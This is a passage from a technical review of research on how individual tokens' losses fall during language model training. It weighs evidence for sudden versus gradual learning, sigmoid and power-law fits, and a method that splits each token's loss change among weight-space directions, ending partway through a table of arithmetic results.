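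Model size is also a poor substitute for training time. Suppose a token's loss starts at 7 nats and falls to 5 in a small model, 3 in a medium one and 1 in a large one, each time within a few hundred steps. The final loss improves gradually with model size, even though the token's loss dropped suddenly in every run.

Gradual learning can also look sudden when models of different sizes are compared. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, studied checkpoints of Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion weights. They chose six benchmark tasks on which performance stayed low until models reached a critical size. Within individual training runs, scores on these tasks rose gradually, though noisily.

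Xia and colleagues found that models of different sizes make similar predictions once they reach the same average loss. When they plotted the losses of groups of tokens against average loss instead of training time, the curves for different sizes largely overlapped. If a larger model mostly behaves like a smaller one later in training, a token whose loss improves at several sizes probably also improves at several points in training. But the curves average over many tokens, which could hide differences between individual tokens.

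The Pythia comparison also had only one training run per model size, and noise can create false drops or make a single improvement look like several. Michaud and colleagues scored four of the models at 143 checkpoints each, but they used the scores to show how the overall spread of losses shifted during training and did not sort the individual curves.

### Grouping tokens by their gradients

When Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by their gradients to estimate how often each quantum is useful, they assumed that tokens depending on the same quantum use the same weights. The method had four steps:

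1. They chose 10,000 tokens on which the model's loss was below 0.1 nats, which means it gave the correct token a probability above 90%. They left out tokens that completed a three-token sequence from earlier in the text, because copying would explain so many of them.
2. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights in the attention and MLP layers, and scaled it to length 1.
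3. They measured the angle between every pair of gradients. A small angle suggests that the model relies on the same weights for both predictions.
4. A standard algorithm, spectral clustering, then divided the tokens into a chosen number of groups with similar gradients.

With 400 groups, most contained predictions of the same vocabulary entry, usually for the same reason. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, one group consisted of "time" after "Once upon a". A few groups, including the one for numerical sequences, followed a more abstract rule.

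The group sizes agree only loosely with the quantization model's prediction. The slope depends on how many groups the algorithm has to make, so Michaud and colleagues measured it along the outer edge of the curves for many different numbers of groups.

Even a perfect match would be little evidence of how common sudden drops are. The group sizes are meant to show how often the model uses each skill, and the gradients all come from one finished model, so neither shows how quickly the model learned anything. The method also can't estimate the share of monogenic tokens, because it assumes that every token is monogenic. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic", and they chose low-loss tokens partly because they expected more of them to be monogenic.

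A better test would be to check whether the losses of the tokens in a group all drop at about the same point in training, as they should if the tokens share one quantum. Michaud and colleagues did not report following the groups through earlier checkpoints.

### Tokens along training time

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) followed single tokens through training in much more detail in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained a model with 124 million weights five times, changing the random starting weights and the order of the text. Each run lasted a million steps and produced 222 checkpoints, spaced 100 steps apart at the start and 25,000 apart at the end. Late in training, each gap was therefore about 2.5% of the steps so far. They then computed the loss at every checkpoint for a million tokens sampled from text outside the training data.

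Individual tokens often had sudden falls or rises in loss, and many of these recurred in all five runs. Chang and colleagues measured how similar the runs were by fitting a flexible curve to each token's losses and computing the distance between curves. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens.

That figure shows that a token's loss curve is highly reproducible, but not that it contains a sudden drop. The distance between two curves depends on their height as well as their shape, and some tokens are harder to predict than others. The average loss on a token over the last quarter of training had a correlation of 0.98 between runs. Two smooth curves at the same unusual height would therefore match closely.

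The sudden changes that recur across runs are more informative. Each run saw the text in a different order, so an unusual batch can't explain why a token's loss changed at a similar time in all of them. Chang and colleagues argue that the model must reach a certain state before it can learn some things, perhaps because one ability depends on another. This fits the idea of circuits with several parts, though it doesn't identify any circuit. The runs also shared their training settings, which may have influenced the timing.

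They also asked what predicts when a model learns a token. They defined a token's age of acquisition as the point on a logarithmic time axis where the token's fitted loss curve first falls halfway from the loss of a random guess to the curve's minimum. A token's frequency in the training data explained 76% of the variation in this age, and models learned common tokens earlier. Adding five other properties, including the length of the preceding text and the token's part of speech, raised the total only to 78%.

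However, this measure can detect a different event from the sudden drop of interest. A random guess over 50,000 vocabulary entries has a loss of 10.8 nats. If a token makes up one in a thousand tokens of the training data and its loss eventually reaches 3.5 nats, the halfway mark is about 7.2 nats. A model that predicts tokens from their frequency alone already has a loss of 6.9 nats on that token. The token therefore counts as acquired before the model has learned anything about its context, even if a sudden drop of 3 nats comes much later.

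Some tokens seem to be acquired early only because the model never learns them. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that had very early ages of acquisition but were very unlikely given the four tokens before them. For 96% of these, the loss never improved on a random guess by more than 5%.

### Learning in stages

A token's loss can fall in several steps because the model moves from crude statistics to finer ones. An *n*-gram probability is the chance of a word given only the *n* − 1 words before it, estimated by counting sequences in the training data, so a 1-gram probability is just the word's frequency. Chang and colleagues found that their models' predictions came closest to the 1-gram probabilities at around step 1,000, and then to the 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram probabilities in that order.

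Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same order in 1,418 checkpoints. Their models had 14 million to 12 billion weights and included two non-transformer designs. At each checkpoint, they predicted the log-probability the model gave to each of about 78,000 words from three properties: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words.

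All the models went through three phases. First, the influence of frequency rose sharply. Then it fell while the influence of the 5-gram probability grew. Finally, both changed more slowly. At the peak of the first phase, the three properties together explained 86% to 98% of the variation between words, depending on the model. After the earliest steps, they always explained at least half.

A hypothetical token might have a frequency of 1 in 10,000, a 2-gram probability of 1 in 100 and a 5-gram probability of 1 in 2. If a model matched these statistics in turn, the token's loss would fall from 9.2 nats to 4.6 and then to 0.7. The loss curve would have two large drops, or one long decline if the model moved between the statistics slowly. For a token that is common overall but rare after the preceding word, loss would rise when the model moved from overall frequency to 2-gram probability.

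The phases don't show which kind of curve is typical. Michaelov and colleagues fitted one equation to all the words at each checkpoint, so a gradual shift from frequency to 5-grams could equally mean that every word's probability moved gradually or that each word's probability jumped at a different time. Because the phases are consistent across models, they are good evidence about the order of learning, but not about how sudden it is.

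### What the measured percentages mean

Two studies sort tokens into categories and count them. Xia and colleagues used about 102,000 tokens from 50 book extracts. For each token, they fitted a straight line to its perplexity (one divided by the probability of the correct token) across checkpoints. They labelled a token as falling or rising if the slope was statistically significant, and as stagnated if it wasn't and the first and last values were within 5% of the token's average. Only about 60% of tokens fitted any of these categories. Many of the rest fluctuated too much.

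Fitting a straight line to the loss can't separate sudden drops from gradual ones. On a series of 18 checkpoints, a steady decline and a flat curve with one clean step down both get the label "falling", unless the step is right next to either end. The main comparisons also begin after 10% of training, or about 30 billion tokens, long after induction heads would normally have formed.

The stagnated tokens were mostly function words, punctuation and the later parts of split words. Their share grew during training, so fewer tokens were still changing in a consistent direction near the end. Any count of sudden drops will therefore depend on which part of training it covers.

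The other study, *Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), took a pretrained model with about a billion weights and trained it on another 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, saving a checkpoint every billion tokens. It sorted about 320,000 validation tokens by their net change in loss, using a threshold of 0.2. The loss fell for 26% of tokens, rose for 12%, stayed low for 51% and stayed high for 11%.

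These percentages show whether each token's loss rose or fell overall, but not how quickly. A token whose loss fell by 0.3 nats in one jump is in the same category as one that improved by 0.02 nats at every checkpoint. Many tokens in the two unchanged categories also fluctuated widely, so "stayed low" doesn't mean that the curve was flat. A lasting drop of more than 0.2 should put a token in the falling category unless a rise elsewhere offsets it, so probably at most about a quarter of tokens had one. This rough limit applies only to extra training on specialised text, after the model had already learned about half of the tokens.

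The studies differ as much in what they count as in what they find:

| Study | What each curve follows | How tokens are sorted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Seven model sizes, one run each | By inspection | Some improve at one size, most at several |
| Xia and colleagues | Checkpoints of six OPT models | Slope of a straight line | About 60% are falling, rising or stagnated |
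| Chang and colleagues | 222 checkpoints in each of five runs | Size of a change, in selected groups only | No overall share of sudden changes |
| Lin and colleagues | One checkpoint per billion tokens of extra training | Net change in loss | 26% fall, 12% rise, 62% change little overall |
| Michaelov and colleagues | 1,418 checkpoints of many models | No sorting of single tokens | Three phases across all words |

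Chang and colleagues come closest to defining "sudden" numerically. In a small group of 269 tokens that had large temporary rises in loss but ended with a very low loss, they found that 92% had a rise of more than 2.5 bits (1.7 nats), which makes the correct token about 5.7 times less probable. The 92% can't be generalized to other tokens, because they selected these tokens for their rises. The 2.5-bit threshold sets a minimum size for the change but no maximum duration.

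The invented token whose loss goes from 9.2 nats to 4.6 to 0.7 shows how much the definition matters. If its two drops came at different model sizes, Michaud and colleagues would call it polygenic. Xia and colleagues would label it as falling, as would Lin and colleagues. It has two large changes by the 2.5-bit criterion. Wang and colleagues would give it one learning time, because they use a single S-shaped curve.

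None of these studies therefore supports an estimate of what percentage of tokens improve suddenly or gradually. The million curves that Chang and colleagues collected would be a good basis for one, since they come from randomly sampled tokens, five runs and fairly dense checkpoints. An analyst could, for example, count the tokens for which at least 80% of the lasting fall in loss happened while the training step count grew by no more than 10%. The result would depend on both thresholds, so reporting the whole distribution of how long the drops take would be more useful.

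## Do drops at different times account for the whole loss curve?

Wang and colleagues argue that drops at different times do account for the whole loss curve. They fitted an S-shaped curve with a single drop to the loss of each validation token, and found that they could reconstruct the slope of the average loss from the timing of the drops alone. They think the average falls as a power law because a model learns many tokens early and fewer and fewer later. The reconstruction is accurate, but it could be just as accurate if most tokens improved slowly.

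### One S-shaped curve per token

A power law in the average could have three origins, according to Wang and colleagues. It could come from the training process as a whole, for example from the schedule or from noise. Each token's loss could itself fall as a power law. Or the model could learn different tokens at different times, which is the explanation they favour. To measure those times, they describe each token's loss with a sigmoid:

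ℓ(*a*) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(*a* − τ))], where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*)

Here *a* is the position along the training axis, and ℓ_after is the loss after the drop. The learning time τ is the centre of the drop, Δ is its size, and λ is its sharpness. If ℓ_after is 1 nat, Δ is 2 nats, τ is step 50,000 and λ is 0.001 per step, the loss is 2.99 nats at step 45,000, 2.00 at step 50,000 and 1.01 at step 55,000.

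The rate at which this loss falls is a symmetric bell, which they call a learning pulse:

rate of fall = (Δλ/4) × sech²(λ(*a* − τ)/2)

The bell is centred on τ and its area is Δ. A larger λ makes it taller and narrower. Δ can be negative, so the formula also covers tokens whose loss rises. Wang and colleagues use the formula to pick out the main drop in a noisy curve, and don't claim that learning follows it exactly.

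Their main run trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, including books, papers, mathematics and code. It was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The learning rate rose during the first 10% of the run and then stayed constant, so changes in the learning rate can't explain the later shape of the curve.

They repeated the analysis on two other axes, the amount of training data and model size. For the first, they trained a model with 290 million weights on between 1 and 35 billion tokens, in 50 runs. For the second, they trained models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion weights on 10 billion tokens each, in 60 runs. Here τ is the amount of data or the model size at which a token's loss falls, and each curve joins the best results from separate runs.

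### What the fits show

The learning times had a heavy tail close to a power law on all three axes. The median drop was 0.815 nats, which makes the correct token about 2.3 times as probable.

Wang and colleagues compared the shapes of the drops by shifting the pulses so that their centres lined up. They sorted tokens into 40 groups by learning time, and the average pulse looked much the same in every group. It also hardly differed between kinds of text, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 between the average pulses from different domains (1 means identical shapes). For two bell-shaped pulses of this form, that implies widths within about 7% of each other.

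They then gave every token the same average pulse, so tokens differed only in when they were learned, and combined the pulse with the learning times using the convolution derived earlier. The result closely matched the slope of the average loss on each axis. To check that the match didn't depend on one design or corpus, they trained ordinary models with 19 million weights on 3 billion tokens, using three mixtures of text and two tokenizers. The reconstruction had an R² of 0.955 to 0.988, where 1 would be a perfect match.

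The learning times follow a plausible order. Models learned frequent tokens earlier, as Chang and colleagues had found with a different measure. Models also learned tokens earlier when a short context was enough to predict them. For each token, Wang and colleagues found the shortest context that gave 90% of the predictive performance of the full context. The mean learning time rose steadily with this length, up to contexts of more than 256 tokens. On average, models learned tokens from books, papers and general web text first, then mathematics, then code.

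These trends overlap, so they don't show why code is learned late. Code may need longer contexts, contain rarer tokens, or make up less of the training data. The learning times are still useful, since giving more weight to passages with many tokens due to be learned soon made the validation loss fall 11% faster.

### Changing the difficulty by design

The distribution of difficulty is unknown for natural text but known for the arithmetic task described earlier, where longer expressions are harder. With ten equally common lengths, the average curve was nearly straight. Wang and colleagues also tried a mixture in which the frequency of length *L* was proportional to 1/*L*², so the shortest expressions made up about 65% of the data and the longest about 0.6%. This changed the shape of the average curve, but the reconstruction still followed its slope.

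However, they changed the validation set along with the training set. Even if the loss on every expression had followed the same path as before, the average would have changed shape, because 65% of it now came from the shortest expressions. The experiment confirms that the mix of difficulties shapes the average, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from what the model learned and how much came from how the examples were weighted.

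A fixed validation set of 10,000 expressions gives a cleaner comparison. For 5,955 of them, the learning time fell within the observed part of training under both mixtures. Wang and colleagues ranked the expressions by when each model learned them, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87. The rankings agreed less closely for expressions that the models learned late.

That correlation could come almost entirely from expression length. Suppose the retained expressions had only three lengths, all equally common, and both models learned them strictly from shortest to longest. The correlation would be 0.89 even if the order within each length were random. The result shows that models learn easy expressions before hard ones under both mixtures, but it is only weak evidence that each expression has its own stable learning time.

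### Different drops, same average

As the convolution implies, the average loss can't reveal how wide the individual drops are. Suppose the learning times follow a normal distribution, and each token's rate of improvement is also a normal curve centred on its learning time. The slope of the average loss is then a normal curve too, and its variance is the sum of the other two variances. The following cases therefore produce exactly the same average loss curve:

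| Standard deviation of learning times | Standard deviation of each drop | Standard deviation of the average curve's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 4,899 steps | 1,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
| 4,000 steps | 3,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
| 0 steps | 5,000 steps | 5,000 steps |

In the first case, tokens improve quickly at widely scattered times. In the last, every token improves slowly and at the same time, so differences in timing don't help explain the loss curve.

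Wang and colleagues fit each token's loss separately, which gives them more evidence than the average curve would. But a sigmoid can closely fit the loss of a token that has no sudden drop, because sigmoids can take many shapes. If λ is large, the curve is almost a vertical step. If λ is so small that the drop would take much longer than the whole run, the observed part can be almost a straight line. If τ is well before the first checkpoint, the observed part is an exponential decay with no plateau at the start.

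The reconstruction doesn't settle this either. As long as the fits have no systematic error, their average will match the average loss whether the drops are wide or narrow. Giving every token the same pulse also changes the result little when the density of learning times varies slowly. But the reconstruction would fail if, say, late drops were much larger than early ones, so its success does show that the number of tokens with a given learning time predicts well how fast the average loss is falling at that time.

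The R² values are also weaker evidence than they look. A loss curve that follows a power law is much steeper at the start than later, so the first few checkpoints account for nearly all the variation in its slope. For example, if excess loss is proportional to *t*^−0.5 and is measured at 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, a reconstruction that gets the slope exactly right at the first five and predicts no learning at the other 95 would have an R² of 0.986. Computing R² on the logarithm of the slope would avoid this problem. In the main run, an ordinary power law that uses no information about single tokens also matched the slope closely.

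All fitted pulses are symmetric bells, so they can differ only in height and width, and averaging over thousands of tokens hides even those differences. In the arithmetic task, both Δ and λ varied from token to token, although neither had a strong trend with learning time. Two domains with similar mixtures of fast and slow drops would have nearly identical average pulses.

### How long does a typical drop take?

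The sharpness λ is the most direct evidence about suddenness. A sigmoid has completed 10% of its drop when λ(*a* − τ) = −ln 9 and 90% when λ(*a* − τ) = ln 9, so the middle 80% of the drop takes

2 ln 9 / λ ≈ 4.39 / λ

The median λ was 0.313, which gives a width of about 14 units of the training axis. Wang and colleagues don't state what the unit is, and the answer makes a great difference. For the run of 300 billion tokens, the possibilities include:

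| If one unit is | The middle 80% of a typical drop takes | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| One training step | 14 steps | Far below 1% |
| One billion tokens | 14 billion tokens | 4.7% |
| 1,000 steps, with batches the size of Pythia's | 14,000 steps | 10% |
| 1% of the run | 14% of the run | 14% |

A width of 14 steps is implausible, since measuring it would require checkpoints only a few steps apart. The other three would all count as localised, but a drop that takes a seventh of the run is much slower than the nearly instant jumps that "stepwise" suggests.

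Whatever the unit, a drop of fixed width is less sudden early in training than late. Under the definition suggested in the previous section (80% of the fall while the step count grows by at most 10%), a drop that takes 14 units is sudden only if it is centred after about unit 147. If the unit is a billion tokens, that is almost halfway through the run. A drop centred at 20 billion tokens would last from 13 to 27 billion, and the amount of training would double in that time. Because learning times are concentrated early in training, many tokens with a typical λ would not count as sudden. The tokens most likely to qualify are in the sparse tail of late learning times.

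The median also doesn't show how much λ varies in natural text. Some tokens could have drops many times sharper than the typical one, and others could improve throughout the run. A plot of drop width against learning time, both measured in training steps, would resolve most of these questions.

### Sigmoids against gradual curves

Wang and colleagues rely on example curves to reject the idea that single tokens follow power laws. They don't report fitting power laws or other gradual curves to the same tokens and comparing the errors. Their larger display of curves from natural text shows five tokens from each interval of learning times, chosen because they were "high-signal". This is a reasonable way to illustrate the method, but it favors tokens with large, clean drops over ones that improve slowly and noisily.

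They did fit a power law to the average loss on each training passage, to predict which passages would be worth sampling more often. A passage contains many tokens, so its average loss could fall smoothly either because the tokens' losses drop suddenly at different times or because they all fall gradually.

*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* reached a different conclusion about single tokens, based on several training runs of OLMo-2, an open language model, with different amounts of data. The per-token loss curves were often noisy and had no obvious shape in common, though power laws approximated a substantial fraction of them well. The average loss followed the familiar power law only when it included enough tokens, and the fit improved quickly as more were added.

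The two studies agree that the smooth loss curve is an average of very different token curves. They disagree about the shape of those token curves, probably in part because each study fits a different family of functions. A sigmoid and a power law can both fit a noisy curve with a modest drop with small errors. The sigmoid also has an advantage in a simple comparison of errors because it has four adjustable parameters, while a power law with a floor has three.

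A fair test would fit both families to randomly chosen tokens, using only some of the checkpoints, and compare how well they predict the loss at the remaining checkpoints. It should also include a two-drop curve, because neither family would fit well if a token's loss fell in stages.

### Gradual learning can also produce a power law

The average loss could still fall as a power law if no token ever dropped suddenly. The simplest examples are linear and kernel models, which learn how to combine a fixed set of features but don't learn new features. When such a model trains on squared error, its error splits into independent parts, and each part shrinks exponentially at its own rate *r*. If the parts with rate *r* have a total weight proportional to *r*^(β−1), the remaining error at time *t* is proportional to

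∫ *r*^(β−1) e^(−*rt*) d*r* = Γ(β) *t*^−β

where the integral runs over all positive rates and Γ(β) is a constant. With β = 0.5, this gives the same *t*^−0.5 curve as staggered sudden drops with a suitable tail. Yet every part of the error falls fastest at the very start and has no plateau. The power law comes from a wide range of speeds instead of a wide range of starting times.

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) exactly solves a model of this kind with fixed random features. Power laws in the statistics of the data produce power laws in the loss as the model and dataset grow. The loss levels off when the power law in the data ends.

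Such models are an imperfect guide to language models, which do learn new features. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, and Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) point out in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that squared error in a linear model is far removed from next-token prediction. The models still show that a power law in the average loss doesn't require sudden learning.

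Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, found a gradual mechanism that arises when training with the same loss as language models. They studied only the last layer, which turns a vector into a score for each possible token. The softmax function then converts the scores to probabilities. To give one token a probability near 1, the layer has to score it far above the others, so its weights have to grow.

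In their model, the weights soon point in the right direction, and from then on mainly their overall size *b* increases. When *b* is large but still well below its target, the excess loss is proportional to 1/*b*. The force that makes *b* grow is the slope of the loss, which is proportional to 1/*b*². Growth therefore slows down as the model becomes more confident:

d*b*/d*t* ∝ 1/*b*², so *b* ∝ *t*^(1/3) and the excess loss ∝ *t*^(−1/3)

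Each doubling of training time removes about 21% of the excess loss. This doesn't require a power law in the data, as long as the correct predictions are mostly confident. If the weights point the right way from the start, the loss on a confidently predictable input falls fastest at the beginning and then steadily slows. The loss takes longest to fall on inputs where a wrong token scores nearly as high as the right one.

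Liu and colleagues found that predictions in the Pythia models were peaked enough for the argument to apply, and that the average loss followed the one-third law. But their model takes the vectors entering the last layer as given, so it leaves out the formation of circuits such as induction heads. A new circuit could suddenly lower a token's loss, and the last layer could then keep lowering it slowly for the rest of training.

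The exponent alone doesn't identify the mechanism, partly because it depends on how researchers fit the curve. Michaud and colleagues measured exponents of 0.037 to 0.06 for training steps in the Pythia models, far below one third. The treatment of the loss floor, the loss that no amount of training can remove, probably explains some of the gap. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving the floor out of the fit can reduce the exponent to less than half its correct value.

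### A power law without a long tail in the data

Michaud and colleagues' quantization model gets its power law from rare skills, and Wang and colleagues likewise attribute the heavy tail of learning times to the structure of language. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether a power law requires a heavy tail in the data. They trained small transformers on random walks over a network of 8,192 points joined by about 53,000 random links. Each point is a token, and the next token is one of its neighbours, chosen with equal probability. A point has about 13 neighbours on average, so even a perfect model has a loss of about 2.6 nats.

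Over a long walk, every move from one point to a neighbour is equally common. If each move were a separate skill, the quantization model would predict that a network learns them all at about the same time. But the excess loss fell as a power law, with average exponents of 0.75 for the amount of data and 1.03 for model size. In the data-size fits, an exponential curve had about 24 times the mean squared error of a power law.

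A loss curve can follow a power law even if nothing is learned in a single step. For example, a simple model could estimate the probability of each move by counting how often it occurs in the training data. The estimates would become a little more accurate with every example, and the excess loss would be roughly proportional to one divided by the amount of data, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

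The transformers' exponent was 0.75 rather than 1, so they weren't simply counting. Barkeshli and colleagues compared the final losses of separate models and didn't track single tokens through training, so their result doesn't rule out sudden drops. It does show that a power law in the loss is weak evidence for a long tail of rare skills. Language does have such tails, though, and they may still determine the loss curves of language models.

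### Longer contexts, later learning

The account of Cagnetta and colleagues has most in common with staggered learning. They ask how far back in a text a model can usefully look after training on *P* tokens. Tokens that are further apart are less strongly related, and a small dataset contains too much chance variation to reveal weak relationships. If the strength of the relationship at distance *n* falls as *n*^−β, and the chance variation falls as P^−1/2, the two are equal at

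*n*\* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The model can learn relationships up to about this distance. (This β describes the text and has no connection with the exponent in the earlier formulas.) They also assume that the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous *n* tokens, approaches its floor as *n*^−γ. Substituting *n*\* for *n* gives

excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

They estimated γ as 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of short artificial children's stories, and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. If β were 1, four times as much data would double the usable context, which would remove about 20% of the excess loss for TinyStories. With both measured exponents, the formula closely matched the loss curves of two kinds of transformer, without any constant adjusted to fit those curves. The prediction isn't wholly independent of the models, because they estimated γ from the losses of a trained transformer. Counting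 long sequences directly would have taken far too much text.

This agrees well with the finding that tokens with long dependencies are learned later. Cagnetta and colleagues also computed a separate average loss curve for each context length, and the curves nearly coincided after they rescaled the axes by the two exponents. The drop for a longer context therefore comes later and is proportionally stretched out. But the pulses that Wang and colleagues measured had about the same width whenever they occurred. Both findings could be true if the loss on each token that needs a long context drops as quickly as on other tokens, but these drops are more spread out in time.

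They could also both be true if single tokens improve gradually. The formula depends only on averages, and each point on the curves comes from a separate model trained on a different amount of text. If ten words of context helped a little in predicting a token, a hundred helped a little more, and a thousand helped more again, the token's loss would fall in several stages or continuously, and the formula would be the same.

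### Tokens that improve at several model sizes

A sigmoid can describe only one drop, so fitting a single sigmoid to each token's loss across model sizes can't show that most tokens improve in one step. If a token's loss fell by 0.3 nats at each of three sizes, the fit would probably be one broad drop of about 0.9 nats centred on the middle size. The single-sigmoid fits therefore needn't contradict Michaud and colleagues, who found that most tokens improve at several sizes.

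The studies also cover different ranges of model size: the largest Pythia model that Michaud and colleagues compared is more than 300 times the size of the smallest, while for Wang and colleagues the ratio is about 15. On a logarithmic scale, the second range is less than half as wide. A token with three or four separate improvements across the first range could easily have only one or two within the second.

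Drops at different times could still add up to the whole loss curve if many tokens improve several times, but each token would have to be counted once per drop, which a single sigmoid doesn't allow.

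## Can a sudden change be hidden inside a single token's curve?

A single token's curve can, in principle, hide a sudden change. If predicting a token takes several skills, its loss can fall smoothly even though the model learned each skill abruptly. To look for such changes, Kangaslahti and colleagues developed POLCA, a method that divides each token's loss change among the directions in which the weights moved. Their results in arithmetic are striking, but they depend heavily on the choice of directions, and the evidence from English text is limited.

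### Several skills behind one token

Suppose a prediction depends on five skills, each of which lowers the token's loss by 0.5 nats. If each drop takes 10,000 steps and a new one begins every 5,000 steps, two drops overlap at all times except during the first and last 5,000 steps. While two overlap, the loss falls steadily by 0.1 nats per 1,000 steps. But if each drop took only 100 steps, the curve would show five obvious drops. Staggered drops are easier to see in one token's curve than in a dataset's, where thousands of them overlap.

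Noise can also hide a small change in a token's loss, and so can cancellation, when one movement of the weights lowers that loss while another raises it.

Clustering tokens by their ordinary loss curves doesn't solve this problem. A token that needs three skills may improve alongside one group of tokens early on and a different group later, but clustering puts it in only one group. If the model learns two unrelated skills at the same time, clustering may also put their tokens in the same group. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore look for the separate contributions within each token's curve, which the single sigmoids of Wang and colleagues can't capture.

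### Choosing the directions

A model with 9.5 million weights can be treated as a point in a space of 9.5 million dimensions, and training moves that point. A direction in this space is a fixed set of proportions in which the weights can change together. An older method, Loss Change Allocation, credits each change in the average loss to individual weights. POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation) credits changes in each token's loss to directions, which can combine many weights.

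POLCA chooses directions by their curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. In a narrow valley, curvature is high across the valley, where a steep descent soon becomes a steep climb, and low along the floor. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives that gives the curvature in every direction, and its top eigenvector is the direction of highest curvature. Kangaslahti and colleagues expected high-curvature directions to be interpretable because gradients along them differ strongly between examples, so a direction might separate one kind of example from another.

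They choose the directions in three steps:

1. At an early checkpoint, find the direction in which the average training loss has the highest curvature.
2. At each later checkpoint, find the direction of highest curvature among those at right angles to all the directions already chosen.
3. Discard any direction along which the training movement raised the average loss overall.

This gave 50 directions for the arithmetic model, one every 200 steps, and 30 for the English model before the discards. (The stated interval for English is 750 steps, but a run of 14,000 steps has room for fewer than 20 directions at that spacing.)

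Interest in high-curvature directions goes back to *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018). It found that the gradient soon lies mostly within a small set of these directions, and suggested that most learning might happen there. Later research undermined that suggestion. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations*, presented in 2026, notes that updates confined to the highest-curvature directions do not meaningfully reduce the loss. It argues that these directions are more useful for explaining how the curvature itself changes.

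The valley shows how both findings can be true. Random variation between batches bounces the weights between the steep walls, producing large gradients across the valley, while lasting progress happens along the floor. Kangaslahti and colleagues accept that the very top directions probably reflect this bouncing. Their third step is meant to remove such directions, and the right-angle rule makes each new direction perpendicular to those already chosen.

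### Splitting up a token's loss

Between checkpoints *t* and *t* + 1, the change in the loss of token *i* is approximately

Δℓᵢ ≈ Σ_b [b · ∇ℓᵢ(θ_t)] × [b · (θ_{t+1} − θ_t)]

where θ_t is the list of weights at checkpoint *t*, and the sum runs over the chosen directions *b*, each of length 1. The first bracket is the token's slope along *b*, meaning how fast its loss changes as the weights move that way. The second is how far the weights moved along *b*. Adding up one direction's contributions since the start of training gives the token's projected loss along that direction. It starts at zero and becomes negative if movement along the direction has helped.

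Here is an invented token with two directions, A and B. The weights move 0.1 units along each direction in every interval.

| Interval | Slope along A | Slope along B | Change from A | Change from B | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −1 | −5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | −6 | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The token's ordinary loss falls in a straight line. Its projected loss along A falls by 1.1 nats in the first two intervals and then almost stops, while its projected loss along B hardly changes at first and then falls by 1.1 nats.

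The slopes are specific to this token, but the distance the weights move is the same for every token. A burst of movement along A would therefore produce a simultaneous jump for every token with a slope along A. A newly learned skill should also produce simultaneous jumps, so shared timing alone can't distinguish it from a brief burst of movement.

The formula assumes that each slope stays constant between checkpoints, which is risky for directions chosen because their slopes change quickly. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore add a correction for curvature. It made almost no difference in the arithmetic test, where the corrected and uncorrected curves had a cosine similarity of 0.99987. (Their table swaps the headings for similarity and distance, so this number appears under distance.) But both curves are approximations, so their agreement doesn't show that either matches the real change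 in loss.

They also don't report how much of each token's loss change the chosen directions account for together. The total could be very different from the change along any one direction. For one arithmetic direction, the projected loss axis has labels down to −4 nats, while the axis for the same tokens' ordinary loss has labels only up to 2. If the curves fill those axes, either movement in other directions offset much of the apparent gain or the approximation is poor.

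### Clustering the projected losses

Kangaslahti and colleagues cluster the projected loss curves separately for each direction, so a token can belong to one group along A and another along B. For each direction, they first remove every token whose projected loss rises overall. HDBSCAN, a standard algorithm, then groups similar curves and marks the rest as outliers, which they also discard.

The first removal takes out an average of 2,361 of 5,000 tokens (47%) per direction in the arithmetic test and 6,656 of 12,600 (53%) in the English test. The researchers interpret this as a sign that any one direction is irrelevant to many tokens. But a removed token's loss went up along the direction, so a typical direction seems to harm about as many tokens as it helps. The remaining curves all fall overall because the researchers selected them for falling, so their fall is not evidence of learning.

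### Finding carries in arithmetic

For the arithmetic test, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer to add pairs of three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 answer digits from 1,250 sums over 10,000 training steps. In 907 + 526 = 1433, the tens digit includes a 1 carried from 7 + 6, but the hundreds digit receives no carry. They tested whether clustering could separate digits that receive a carry from those that don't, without using any information about carries.

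Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits by position but not by carrying. The measure here is purity, the share of a cluster's tokens that involve a carry. The highest purity was 0.514. If the digits being added are random, about 47% of tens and hundreds digits receive a carry, so this is hardly better than picking such digits at random. With POLCA, the best cluster had a purity of 0.973 and contained 74% of the carry tokens that remained after the removals. (These figures leave out clusters made up mainly of carries into the thousands place, where the model only has to predict 0 or 1.)

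Kangaslahti and colleagues also counted clusters with a hidden breakthrough, which they define as one that comes after the average loss has flattened, at about step 1,000. They repeated both measurements with other kinds of curve and other directions:

| What they clustered | Highest carry purity | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.514 | 0% |
| Change in ordinary loss between checkpoints | 0.524 | 0% |
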